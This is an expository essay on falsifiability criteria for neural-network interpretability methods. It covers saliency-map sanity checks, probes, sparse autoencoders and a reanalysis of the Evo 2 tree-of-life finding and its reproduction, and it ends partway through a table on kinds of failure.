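# Falsifiability criteria for interpretability methods in AI

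## What would it take to refute a claim about the inside of a model?

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every number in it, but a large model has billions of them, and no person chose their values. Researchers therefore use methods that turn the numbers into something people can understand, such as a map, a direction, a circuit diagram or a sentence. A falsifiability criterion for such a method is an observation, specified in advance, that would show the method's account of the network to be wrong.

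A network is made up of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set by training, and passes on a new list. The list that a layer produces for a given input is its activation, and each position in the list is a neuron, or unit. An activation with 4,000 positions is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, in which one can compute distances and angles. A direction in this space is another list of the same length. To find how strongly an activation points along a direction, one multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. For example, with three neurons, the activation (2, −1, 3) has a strength of 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). A single neuron is also a direction, such as (1, 0, 0). A feature is a property of the input, such as positive sentiment, and researchers say that a direction represents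 a feature when the strength along it rises and falls with that property.

Researchers study activations with five families of methods. Dimensionality reduction (commonly PCA, t-SNE or UMAP) replaces thousands of coordinates with two or three so that people can plot the activations. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An intervention changes activations while the model runs to test which outputs depend on them; removing a component this way is called ablation. Written descriptions explain what an activation or dictionary entry stands for.

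### Popper's criterion

All of these methods produce output whatever the network is doing. A map will have clusters and a dictionary will have entries, and an ingenious reader can find a meaning for most of them. The philosopher Karl Popper met the same difficulty in psychology. In *Science*, a lecture on his early work, Popper (1957) recalled describing a case in 1919 to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings without having seen the child. Popper came to think that the theory could explain any case. On Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who gives his life to save the child needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Popper thought this constant fit, which admirers saw as the theory's strength, was its weakness.

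Popper's contrasting example was Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly displaced. Astronomers could check this during an eclipse, and finding no displacement would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that we would have expected to fail had we not known the theory. In his view, the more a theory forbids, the better it is. He also held that some theories are more open to refutation than others, and he warned that admirers can always save a refuted theory by adding an assumption or reinterpreting its terms. He therefore required that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", a condition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Karl Popper*.

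In logic, one genuine counter-example refutes a universal law. In practice, as the *Karl Popper* entry explains, the observation itself may contain an error, and Popper accepted that scientists often keep a theory despite some contrary evidence. A related problem, named after Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine, is that a hypothesis can only be tested together with the assumptions behind the test. Suppose that a researcher removes a supposed sentiment direction and the model still judges film reviews correctly. The claim about the direction may be false, but it is also possible that the researcher estimated the direction badly or that the model could judge those particular reviews by their star ratings.

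Interpretability researchers have less excuse than most for leaving their claims untested. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point in the network. They even make falsifiability part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for step-by-step causal explanations.

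### Claims about a model and claims about a method

The observations that would refute a claim about one model, such as "This direction carries sentiment," are quite different from those that would refute a claim about a tool, such as "This method finds what models use."

The claim that a direction in a model's activations carries sentiment combines several assertions, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate into three conditions adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must contain information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible to make the activations misrepresent the property. The first condition fails if the activations do not vary with sentiment. The second fails if the model does its sentiment tasks equally well after a researcher removes the information. To test the third, a researcher can copy the relevant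 part of the activations from a run on a glowing review into a run on a hostile one. If the model is no more likely to treat the hostile review as glowing, that counts against the claim. Someone who asserts only the first condition is making a much smaller claim than someone who asserts all three, and should say so.

None of these results would do much to refute a claim about a method. If a tool finds a hundred directions and one turns out to be idle, that error refutes the claim only if the tool's makers promised that it makes none. A pattern of errors would refute the general claim, as would evidence that the tool's output does not depend on what it is supposed to reveal. Researchers can test for this dependence by running the tool on a null model, a system that lacks the mechanism, and seeing whether the output changes. Conversely, a worthless method may still occasionally produce a true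 claim.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make the same demand of experiments in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a position paper from Facebook AI Research. They argue that a researcher has to be able to tell whether a result comes from the method or from the system under study. Researchers must also state what a method is meant to explain. Some critics hold that two networks with identical outputs should receive identical explanations. Morcos and Leavitt were wary of this rule in the workshop version of the paper because many different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. A method meant to show the mechanism fails if it gives identical explanations of two different mechanisms, while a method meant to show only how outputs depend on inputs fails if it gives different explanations of two networks with identical outputs.

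### Four versions of one hypothesis

Leavitt and Morcos blame the field's trouble on too much trust in intuition, and they name five impediments. The main one is a lack of clear, falsifiable hypotheses. The second is reliance on pictures, which can give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not they are faithful. In an example they take from Ferenc Huszár, a neuron responds to random static, but a program that searches for its ideal image may return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that excite the neuron most. The third is that researchers build methods on untested assumptions, such as that a property of a single neuron matters to what the network does. The fourth is that researchers measure too little, which leaves them free to pick the examples they like. The fifth is that few researchers test whether an explanation helps anyone. In one experiment that the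 paper cites, explanatory heatmaps did not improve people's predictions of a model's answers, and in another they helped only weakly.

The most useful part of the paper rewrites one idea three times. The idea concerns feature-selective neurons, which respond more to one property of the input, such as curves, than to others.

| Version | Hypothesis | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function. | None that anyone could specify |
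| Weak | If selectivity is important, the network should contain feature-selective neurons. | A search finds none |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best test accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. | Accuracy holds up after the ablation |
| Strong | Ablating neurons selective for a feature should lower accuracy on inputs with that feature, in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. Rival: if the network relies more on selectivity spread across neurons, removing a direction should cost more than removing single neurons. | Accuracy on those inputs holds up, or falls by amounts unrelated to selectivity; a larger loss from removing directions favours the rival |

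The first version is hard to refute because nobody has said what a network would look like if selective neurons were not its "foundation". A dispute about it would therefore be about what the word means. The second version makes a prediction, but one that is very unlikely to fail, because a large network will contain some neurons that track almost any property. The hypothesis does not specify how many to expect by chance, or account for the possibility that such neurons exist and do nothing.

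The third version makthe hypothesis causal by specifying an experiment and the expected direction of its result. It is still easy to satisfy, because removing any working part may do some harm, and the hypothesis does not require selective neurons to matter more than others. The evidence on that more interesting comparison is mixed. Leavitt and Morcos report earlier work by Morcos and others in which highly selective units in image classifiers were no more important than units with no clear preference. They also cite a study of language models by Dalvi and colleagues as a similar result, but that study found that ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones.

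The fourth version specifies where the damage should occur and how it should grow, so a general decline in accuracy no longer supports it. It can also be tested against a rival account. If the network stores "curve" along a direction that mixes many neurons, removing that direction should do more damage than removing any one of them, so a single pair of experiments can favour one account over the other. This version is much closer to the eclipse prediction than to Adler's theory in how easily an experiment could refute it.

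Leavitt and Morcos's proposal still has gaps. They write that the strong version separates necessity from sufficiency, but both of its experiments remove something, and elsewhere in the paper they say that ablating single neurons cannot show sufficiency. The comparison between neurons and directions is also uneven. Every neuron is itself a direction, so a search over all directions will find one at least as selective as the best neuron, which favors directions unless the experimenter corrects for it. Nobody has yet said how far from proportional the losses may be before the hypothesis fails. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a 2026 study of small language models, argues that the whole field has this problem, because a reader cannot tell a true claim of the form "this head is an induction head" from a story fitted to noise unless the researcher set a numerical threshold before the analysis.

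Whether a result counts against a claim depends on which version of the claim is meant. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues found a neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained only to predict text. Leavitt and Morcos recount that when Donnelly and Roegiest later ablated the neuron, the network could detect sentiment almost as well as before. That result is strong evidence against the claim that the network needs the neuron, but not against the weaker claim that the neuron tracks sentiment.

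Newer methods intervene far more often. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that this brings the methods closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, but they find three remaining faults. Changing a supposed feature often alters several behaviours at once. The same change does not reliably have the same effect on similar inputs. Several distinct features can also appear to control one behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. A hypothesis would be open to refutation on three counts if it predicted where an effect should appear, how large it should be and which rival hypothesis it should outperform.

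### The case of saliency maps

Saliency maps are the best-known case of a method that looked convincing until someone asked what would refute it. A saliency map is a heatmap over an input, usually a photograph, that marks the parts that mattered to the network's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how much the score for the chosen class would change if that pixel changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation modifies this method by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, which gives crisper pictures. Grad-CAM computes a coarser map from the last layer that scans the image for local patterns.

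Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested the general claim that saliency maps show what a network has learned. If they do, destroying what the network has learned should change the maps. The group replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random ones in 17 stages, starting from the output end, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. They did the same with smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

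Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed as the network was randomised, so those methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and a hybrid, Guided Grad-CAM, gave nearly the same picture however much of the network was random. Other methods fell in between. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients over scaled versions of the image, the bird in a test photograph was still visible after several stages of randomisation, even though the pattern of positive and negative values had disappeared almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues explained that such methods in effect multiply the gradient by the image, and an image multiplied by noise still looks like the image. Leavitt and Morcos later wrote that many of the methods produced nearly identical maps after randomisation, which slightly overstates these results.

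The group also compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses no network and no training data, yet its output looked very similar to several of the maps. People expect a bird classifier to use the outline of the bird, so a map that traces outlines will seem right to them whatever the classifier does.

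Yona and Greenfeld (2021) challenged this test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They objected that when a picture contains only one digit, a trained and a random network may both respond to it, so two similar maps can both be right. They built tasks in which the right maps differ between the two networks. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, marking only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. The comparison relies largely on looking at example maps, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, but it shows that the earlier failure depended partly on the choice of pictures.

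*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) criticises the randomisation test itself. A map of pure noise passes easily, because two samples of noise never resemble each other. Guided Backpropagation fails the test, yet it did better than the plain gradient when Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and measured how well each map predicted the change in the output. They also argued that a correct map should partly survive randomisation of the upper layers. If the untouched lower layers ignore the grass in a picture, the whole network ignores it, whatever the upper layers do. They still hold that an explanation must depend on the model, but they reject the test as the sole ground for ranking or discarding methods. That seems right, because a pass shows very little, and a failure calls for checking the pictures and the similarity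 measure before blaming the method.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods whose scores add up to the model's output and which explain a sum of two models as the sum of their explanations. Integrated Gradients and the popular method SHAP are two such methods. The theorems show that, for model classes as rich as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. Once a user has stated the question exactly, running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can work better.

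Despite all this, saliency methods are still widely used in medical imaging. The randomisation test has become one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary diagnostic and cites its shortcomings, while *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports it because a method can score well on other measures and still be largely independent of the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) tabulates published results in which Integrated Gradients passes fully and the Grad-CAM family passes partially, roughly the reverse of the 2018 results, and warns that the outcome varies with implementation, architecture and data.

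Tests that hide parts of the image have a similar weakness. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven saliency methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. They removed patches of each scan in the order that each method's map ranked them and averaged the model's confidence as they went. A lower average is better, because confidence should fall fast if the map is right. When they painted the patches black, random order scored 0.355, the best method 0.346 and HiResCAM 0.358. When they made the network skip the patches instead, random order scored 0.512, the two best methods 0.336 and HiResCAM 0.417. If a map had to beat random order to pass, HiResCAM would therefore fail when patches are painted black and pass when they are skipped.

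## How does an embedding differ from an explanation?

An embedding places data points in a space with measurable distances and directions between them. An explanation is a claim about what a model computes, and researchers can use it to predict what the model will do when someone changes its input or activations. Every activation is a function of the input, so a pattern in the inputs can reappear in the activations whether or not later layers use it. An embedding's resemblance to something familiar, such as a map or a family tree, therefore does not by itself explain the model, although researchers often write as though it does.

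### Four claims about one pattern

The claim that a model's activations reflect a property of the input may mean any of four things. The weakest is *presence*, which means that knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property. If the input determines the property, presence is nearly always true, because it fails only when some layer has discarded the information. *Readability* adds that a simple decoder can recover the property from activations it was not trained on, where "simple" needs a definite meaning, such as a weighted sum of the coordinates. *Use* means that the model's output depends on the information. *Procedure* means that the model gets from input to output by certain named steps.

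The table applies these claims to a model that predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence.

| Claim | Example | Would refute it | Would not refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The activations carry information about the species. | The activations have the same distribution for every species. | A linear decoder fails to name the species. |
| Readability | A linear decoder names the species correctly on nine new sequences in ten. | The best linear decoder falls well short of that on new sequences. | The model predicts DNA equally well after a researcher erases the information. |
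| Use | The model relies on the species when it predicts the next letter. | Predictions stay the same after a researcher erases the information completely. | A second decoder, reading other directions, names the species just as well. |
| Procedure | The model tallies short letter combinations, infers the species from the tally, and shifts its predictions towards that species' habits. | Changing the tally inside the model leaves the inferred species as it was. | Someone writes a different program that makes the same predictions. |

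A model can use only information that its activations carry, so use implies presence, and a procedure that involves the species implies use. Use does not imply readability, however. A model may use a property stored in a form that no linear decoder can read, so a failed decoder does not refute use. Presence is hard to refute in practice because nobody can try every decoder. The information condition that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from Harding avoids this problem by requiring enough information to train a successful probe, but that is already a claim of readability.

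### The tree of life in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a DNA model that the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, built with several partners. It predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence from the letters before it. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), it was trained on genomes from all domains of life. *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in August 2025, reports that the model's activations reflect how closely bacterial species are related.

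Goodfire took more than 2,400 species from a public database with an evolutionary tree. The distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them on the tree, which is proportional to the number of mutational differences in 120 marker genes. For each species, the team ran random 4,000-letter stretches of the genome, about 5 per cent of it in total, through Evo 2. They averaged the activations at layer 24 of 32 over the last 2,000 letters of every stretch to get one point per species.

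The random draw is the most careful part of the design. Goodfire drew the stretches independently for each species, so a match between two species could not come from lining up the same gene. Biologists usually work out a family tree by comparing the same gene across species. Here, that would have meant comparing nearly identical sequences from related species, and almost any network gives similar activations for similar sequences.

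Goodfire then compared distances among the points with distances on the tree. In one comparison, it linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path between species through these links, the geodesic distance. Geodesic distance rose with evolutionary distance except at the largest evolutionary distances, where almost every pair included a member of the Mycoplasmatales, bacteria without cell walls.

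The other comparison used a learned subspace. A matrix W turns each activation x into ten numbers, z = W(x − b), where b is a fixed offset. The predicted distance between two species is the angle between their z vectors, multiplied by a constant. Training adjusts W to reduce both the squared error in these distances and the error in rebuilding x from z. Predicted and true distances correlated at 0.98, and the subspace held about 70 per cent of the variance among the species averages. When Goodfire left out whole clades (each an ancestor and all its descendants), the correlation on the missing species was about 0.9.

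The lower of these two correlations is much better evidence. The version of Evo 2 that Goodfire probably used has activations of 4,096 numbers. About 2,400 points in a space that large will almost always be linearly independent, and a linear map can send linearly independent points to any positions, so it could fit even pure noise to the tree of life. Two of Goodfire's results count against that explanation here: species left out at random did about as well as those in the training set, and ten dimensions of noise would hold only about 1 per cent of the variance. But a left-out species is hardly new if a close relative remains in the training set. Arcadia Science (2025) explains the biologist Joseph Felsenstein's general point that species are not independent observations, because they inherit their traits from common ancestors. Leaving out whole clades is the stricter test, and a correlation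 of 0.9 on that test is good support for readability.

Goodfire also investigated what the subspace encodes. A standard prediction program, given only genome-wide statistics on the 340 possible combinations of one to four letters, predicted the subspace activations with a correlation of about 0.9. Related bacteria tend to have similar statistics of this kind, such as how much of the genome consists of G and C, and Goodfire likens them to an author's style. Goodfire suggests that Evo 2 infers the species from the style of the DNA it has processed so far and adjusts its predictions accordingly. This is a sensible hypothesis about use and procedure, but Goodfire ran no intervention to test it and left the study of circuits to later work. Goodfire also constructed the species averages itself. Evo 2 processes one stretch of DNA at a time, so no single run contains the average.

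### A weaker result on a second attempt

In October 2025 a small team in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, spent four and a half days trying to repeat the study using one graphics processor. The team's write-up, *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), reports the same kind of pattern but much lower correlations.

| Distance compared with the evolutionary tree | Goodfire | Reproduction |
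|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance between raw species averages | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Geodesic distance | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Distance in the learned ten-dimensional subspace | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The write-up incorrectly treats 0.98 as Goodfire's result on held-out clades, and so suggests that the last row is not a fair comparison. Goodfire's held-out result was about 0.9. The reproduction scored only 0.504, far below that, even though it trained and scored its subspace on the same species, which is an easier test.

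Differences in data probably account for much of the gap. The reproduction used 2,458 species from three chunks of Evo 2's training data, without choosing them to cover the tree evenly, and Goodfire did not say how it chose its own. Uneven coverage would distort the links between neighbours. The write-up also gives both five samples per genome and 5 per cent coverage, which are inconsistent for a typical bacterium. Five stretches of 4,000 letters cover only half of one per cent of a genome of four million. If five is the right number, the averages were much noisier than Goodfire's. The first row of the table also supports this explanation, since the result for cosine distance, which involves no fitting, had already fallen sharply.

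The fitting may also have gone wrong, since a linear map fitted to 2,458 points in 4,096 dimensions ought to match its own training data much better than 0.504. So the reproduction hardly refutes Goodfire's readability claim. It illustrates Duhem's problem, because Goodfire's description omits so many details, including the choice of species and the training settings, that one could always blame a failed reproduction on them.

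According to the write-up, a dataset used in a later stage of Evo 2's training has taxonomic labels written into the sequences every 131,000 letters. The model therefore seems to have received some explicit information about evolution, though commentators have marvelled that it received none.

### Would a naive encoding do as well?

Goodfire's result prompted a similar search in scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single human cells. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports a structure of eight to ten dimensions that follows the development of blood cells. When Kendiukhov presented the work online as a follow-up to the Evo 2 study, a reader objected that any reasonable representation of DNA should produce something close to the Evo 2 result. Similar DNA gets similar representations, and related species have similar DNA, so distance between representations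 will follow evolutionary distance even in a system that has nothing to do with evolution.

Consider a toy case in which evolution only swaps single letters of DNA, and write each letter as four numbers: A as (1, 0, 0, 0), C as (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. At each site where two sequences have different letters, two of the four numbers differ by 1, which adds 2 to the squared distance. Two sequences that differ at h sites are therefore at squared distance 2h. If no site mutates twice, h is also the number of mutations that separate the two species. Squared distance in this encoding is then exactly proportional to evolutionary distance, but the encoding does not explain evolution.

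Kendiukhov replied that the Evo 2 study had only introduced the scGPT work and was not evidence for it. The interesting part, Kendiukhov said, was how compact and easy to detect the structure is, which is some evidence that the model uses it. The objector agreed, but thought this evidence weak because the same structure would probably appear in a model that didn't use it. Compactness added little to the evidence, since projecting data to a few random dimensions also preserves distances.

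A random projection preserves distances more accurately as its number of dimensions, k, increases. If suitably scaled, it keeps each squared distance correct on average, with a relative error of about √(2/k). At k = 10 the error is 0.45, so a squared distance of 800 will typically come out between 440 and 1,160. At k = 200 the error is 0.1. If squared distances vary across pairs with a standard deviation of half their mean, and the errors are independent, the correlation between projected and true squared distances is 1/√(1 + 10/k). That is about 0.71 at k = 10, and reaching 0.98 takes about 240 dimensions. A random projection of the naive encoding would therefore probably fall well short of Goodfire's result. However, Goodfire trained its projection, and a trained projection of the naive encoding would do better than a random one.

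A more serious limitation of the toy case is that it needs aligned sequences, so that site 17 in one species corresponds to site 17 in the other. Two unrelated stretches of 4,000 letters, with the four letters equally common, differ at about 3,000 sites, so their squared distance is about 6,000 however closely the species are related. The naive encoding would therefore fail on Goodfire's randomly drawn stretches. The objector conceded this but argued that slightly less naive encodings would still work. Another participant named some, including the share of G and C and counts of short letter combinations. Averaging over random stretches preserves these statistics, and they are what Goodfire found in the subspace.

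The same participant proposed a harder test, which was to build a tree from the activations and compare its branching with that of the real tree. Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025) had run a similar test in *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*. They computed distances between the embeddings of related sequences, built a tree by repeatedly joining neighbours, and scored how far its branching departed from a reference tree, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means nothing in common. On each of two collections, trees from Evo 2 scored 0.84, while trees from a count of differing letters (h in the toy case) scored 0.75.

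That result contradicts the idea that distances between Evo 2's raw activations recover evolutionary history. It does not contradict Goodfire's narrower claim, because Ektefaie and colleagues worked with individual proteins and gene families, whereas Goodfire averaged over genomes and trained a subspace to capture the distances.

Two more baselines would do much to settle whether Evo 2 represents relatedness beyond letter statistics. The first would fit the same kind of ten-dimensional subspace to the 340 letter statistics instead of the activations, and score it on the same held-out clades. If this baseline also reaches 0.9, Goodfire's result gives no reason to think that Evo 2 represents relatedness beyond letter statistics. If it reaches only 0.6, the activations hold something more. The correlation of 0.9 that Goodfire reports between letter statistics and subspace activations does not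 settle the question, because it leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained, and that fifth might matter a great deal for relatedness or not at all. The second baseline would use an untrained copy of Evo 2.

The other experiment is an ablation, in which a researcher would erase the subspace while Evo 2 processes ordinary DNA and measure how much worse it predicts the next letter. Erasing any large subspace is likely to worsen predictions, so the researcher should compare the result with the effect of erasing other ten-dimensional subspaces that hold as much variance. A more informative version would replace one species' coordinates in the subspace with another's. If Evo 2 uses these coordinates to represent a species' typical letter patterns, its predictions should shift towards the patterns of the second species. If they don't, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

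Kendiukhov did run ablations in the scGPT work, but on a small stand-alone program exported from the model's blood-cell structure. Kendiukhov compressed this program to 64 components and removed them one at a time. Four components accounted for 66 per cent of the total loss in performance. This shows what the exported program depends on, but scGPT itself may depend on something else. Kendiukhov's earlier stress test of scGPT and a similar model gives a reason for caution, because the attention heads (parts that move information between positions) that best matched known gene regulation were the most dispensable.

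A readable embedding can still be useful. In later work with the Mayo Clinic, Goodfire trained a probe on Evo 2's embeddings to pick out disease-causing genetic variants. The probe scored 0.997 on 839,000 variants, where 1 means every harmful variant ranks above every harmless one. A clinic that wants good predictions can judge the probe by its errors, without knowing whether Evo 2 uses the same information to predict DNA.

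### Features of the activations and features of the model

In 2025 a group of interpretability researchers used four toy examples to argue that the problem is general. Methods that study one layer's activations in isolation, including PCA and sparse autoencoders, are likely to find features of the activations, which describe how the activations are arranged. Researchers instead want features of the model, which are the quantities that its later computations use.

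In the simplest example, a model receives two numbers, x and y, which always lie on an intricate curve. The model processes x and y separately and doesn't use the curve, but anyone can find the curve in its activations. In another example, a sparse autoencoder with 500 dictionary entries divides a curve in ten dimensions into 500 short segments, while the model uses 100 directions, which are coarse along most of the curve and fine where it matters for the output. The activations alone are not enough to determine which division the model uses.

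The most discussed example involves coloured shapes. A model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. A sparse autoencoder is trained to use as few entries as possible for each input. It can represent a red square with a single "red square" entry or with two entries, one for the colour and one for the shape. It therefore learns the combinations, even though the model's later layers read colour and shape separately. The group acknowledged that this preference depends on how many features are active at once. If m colours and m shapes are active, the combinations need m² entries and the separate features need 2m. With three of each, that is nine against six, so the autoencoder would use fewer entries by learning the separate features.

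The last example is a small network that approximates x² with ten neurons. The output is a weighted sum of the ten, so only one direction in their ten-dimensional space affects it. Each neuron outputs zero when its input is negative, so ignoring the neurons' offsets, all activations for positive x lie along one ray and all those for negative x along another. PCA finds the plane of the two rays, as a reader who tried the example confirmed, but it does not identify the direction that affects the output. The output weights give that direction, as does the gradient, taken here with respect to the neurons instead of the pixels.

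Most of the replies accepted the examples but disputed how much they prove. Several readers said one can simply check a feature by changing it and watching the output. The group agreed that this helps, but pointed out that it adds information about the model's later computation, which is what they were asking for. They did not think their argument proved that studying activations must fail. They also did not think that looking at several layers solves everything, since an unused curve can pass unchanged from one layer to the next, and a method that studies both layers will find it twice.

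One reader saw little harm in a method that finds the right features but divides them up differently from the model. The group answered that the same defence would justify listing the individual neurons, which describe the activations completely. The reader agreed but said that human concepts are much harder to find in a list of neurons, and added that models use neither "red square" nor "red" as a concept. On this view, a researcher is translating the model's language into a human one and can use either set of terms, because "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red.

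The two vocabularies differ in what they predict about combinations absent from the autoencoder's training data. Suppose that data included green circles but no green squares. If later layers read colour separately, the model should treat a green square as green, and inserting the activation for "green" into a run on a red square should make the model treat that square as green too. A dictionary of combinations has no entry for a green square, so it yields no prediction about one. The choice between the vocabularies can therefore be tested, but only with data beyond what was used to build the dictionary.

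### What philosophers ask of an explanation

Philosophers of science have disagreed for decades about what counts as an explanation, and their accounts differ in how many of the four claims they require. On the statistical-relevance account, which Wesley Salmon developed in the 1970s, X explains Y if learning X changes the probability of Y. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining ice-cream sales by their correlation with temperature, and add that shark attacks would also work. The relation is also symmetric, because if learning X changes the probability of Y, learning Y changes the probability of X. By this standard, Goodfire's subspace explains the tree of life and the tree explains the subspace, but neither is an account of how Evo 2 predicts DNA.

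James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) sets a higher standard. It holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, provided the intervention affects Y only through X. An explanation describes such dependencies, so it lets us say what would have happened if things had been different. This is close to the claim of use. Erasing the Evo 2 subspace, or replacing one species' coordinates with another's, would be an attempt at a Woodward intervention. A crude erasure might fail his condition, because it might damage predictions by producing activations unlike any that the later layers received in training.

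Ayonrinde and Jaburi require still more. By their definition, a mechanistic explanation must be model-level, ontic and causal-mechanistic as well as falsifiable. Model-level means it concerns the network itself, not the larger system of prompts, sampling rules and tools around it. Ontic means it refers to things that exist in the network, not convenient fictions. Causal-mechanistic means it follows the process from cause to effect without gaps. They cite Woodward to support the last condition, but his account does not require an unbroken chain. Showing that the Evo 2 subspace affects predictions would provide an explanation in Woodward's sense, even if we knew none of the steps in between.

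Goodfire's finding concerns the network itself, and its readability claim is falsifiable. The ten directions are real directions in the activation space, though the averaged points are not states the model ever enters. The finding lacks any causal step. People sometimes fill this gap by saying that Evo 2 represents evolution because this helps it predict DNA. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call this a telic explanation, one that appeals to a purpose, like saying the heart exists to pump blood. It may well be true, but it does not identify what the model does with the representation.

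An explanation can be faithful to a model in two senses. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. For example, two programs can alphabetise the same list of names by different methods, so a description of one is behaviourally faithful to the other but not explanatorily faithful. One formal definition of explanatory faithfulness requires the explanation's intermediate values at each layer to closely match the model's activations at that layer, over a stated range of inputs.

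The x² example shows a problem with taking this definition literally. An explanation that correctly picks out the one direction that matters leaves out the other nine and so matches the activations poorly, while an exact copy of the network matches them perfectly but explains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude the copy by requiring that an explanation compress what it explains in a way that helps people understand it, and elsewhere they say that it should match the network's causal structure. They also accept that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision and by a given measure of precision. For the x² network, a measure that weights each direction by its effect on the output would favour the right explanation, while one that counts all variation equally would favour the copy. The claim that an explanation and a network "closely match" therefore cannot be refuted until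 someone has chosen the measure and specified how close the match must be.

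## What should be written down before the test is run?

A researcher who picks the measure and the threshold after seeing the results can usually find a pair that favours the explanation. Choosing the inputs, layers and comparisons afterwards gives the same freedom. In 2009, neuroscientists demonstrated the problem by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis at the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

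*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects reports of saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches producing plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests removes only the easy cases. The paper attributes the harder ones mainly to evidence that fits many explanations. Researchers can't tell whether their evidence fits many explanations until they have said exactly what they are trying to explain, and the paper proposes a format for saying it.

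### An explanation as a source of answers

In this format, a query is any question about a network that has a definite answer, such as "How confident is the network that this review is positive?" or "How confident would it be if we set this activation to zero?" An explanation is a simpler model that gives its own answers to the queries. An interpretability task has three parts: a probability distribution over queries (μ), a class of admissible explanations (E), such as all linear probes or all subsets of the network's components, and an error measure (D), which gives the distance between two answers. The risk of an explanation e is its expected error:

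L(e) = the average, over queries q drawn from μ, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Which explanation has the lower risk can depend on μ. Suppose explanation X has an error of 0.1 on film reviews and 0.5 on restaurant reviews, while explanation Y has an error of 0.2 on both. If nine queries in ten concern films, X's risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14, which is lower than Y's 0.2. If only half of them do, X's risk rises to 0.3 and Y's is lower. Because risk is an average, an explanation can also have a low risk and still be wrong about every unusual input. Anyone who needs an explanation to hold in rare cases has to give those cases weight in μ or report the worst errors separately.

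Familiar scores such as probe accuracy and circuit faithfulness fit this format. For probe accuracy, each query is which label goes with the given activations, the admissible explanations are linear maps, and the error is the rate of wrong labels. For circuit faithfulness, the query is what the network outputs when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, and the error is the distance between two output distributions. A high score on one task is no evidence about the other.

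Once the three parts are fixed, it is a matter of fact which admissible explanation has the lowest risk. The paper concedes that its format cannot stop authors from choosing a task on which their preferred explanation has the lowest risk, and requires only that they report the choice. This is too lenient, because readers also need to know whether the authors made the choice after seeing the results. The record should therefore include the date of the choice.

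### Four kinds of failure

The paper distinguishes four problems that researchers often group together as "fragility". The table applies them to the claim that a direction in a model's activations carries sentiment.

| Failure | What has gone wrong | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Too little data, or luck across many tests, gave a wrong answer to a good question. | Another 500 reviews give a very different direction. | Repeat with new samples and random seeds. |
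| Misspecification | Even the best admissible explanation fits badly. | The model stores sentiment along a curve that no single direction follows. | The lowest risk in the class stays high with plenty of data. |
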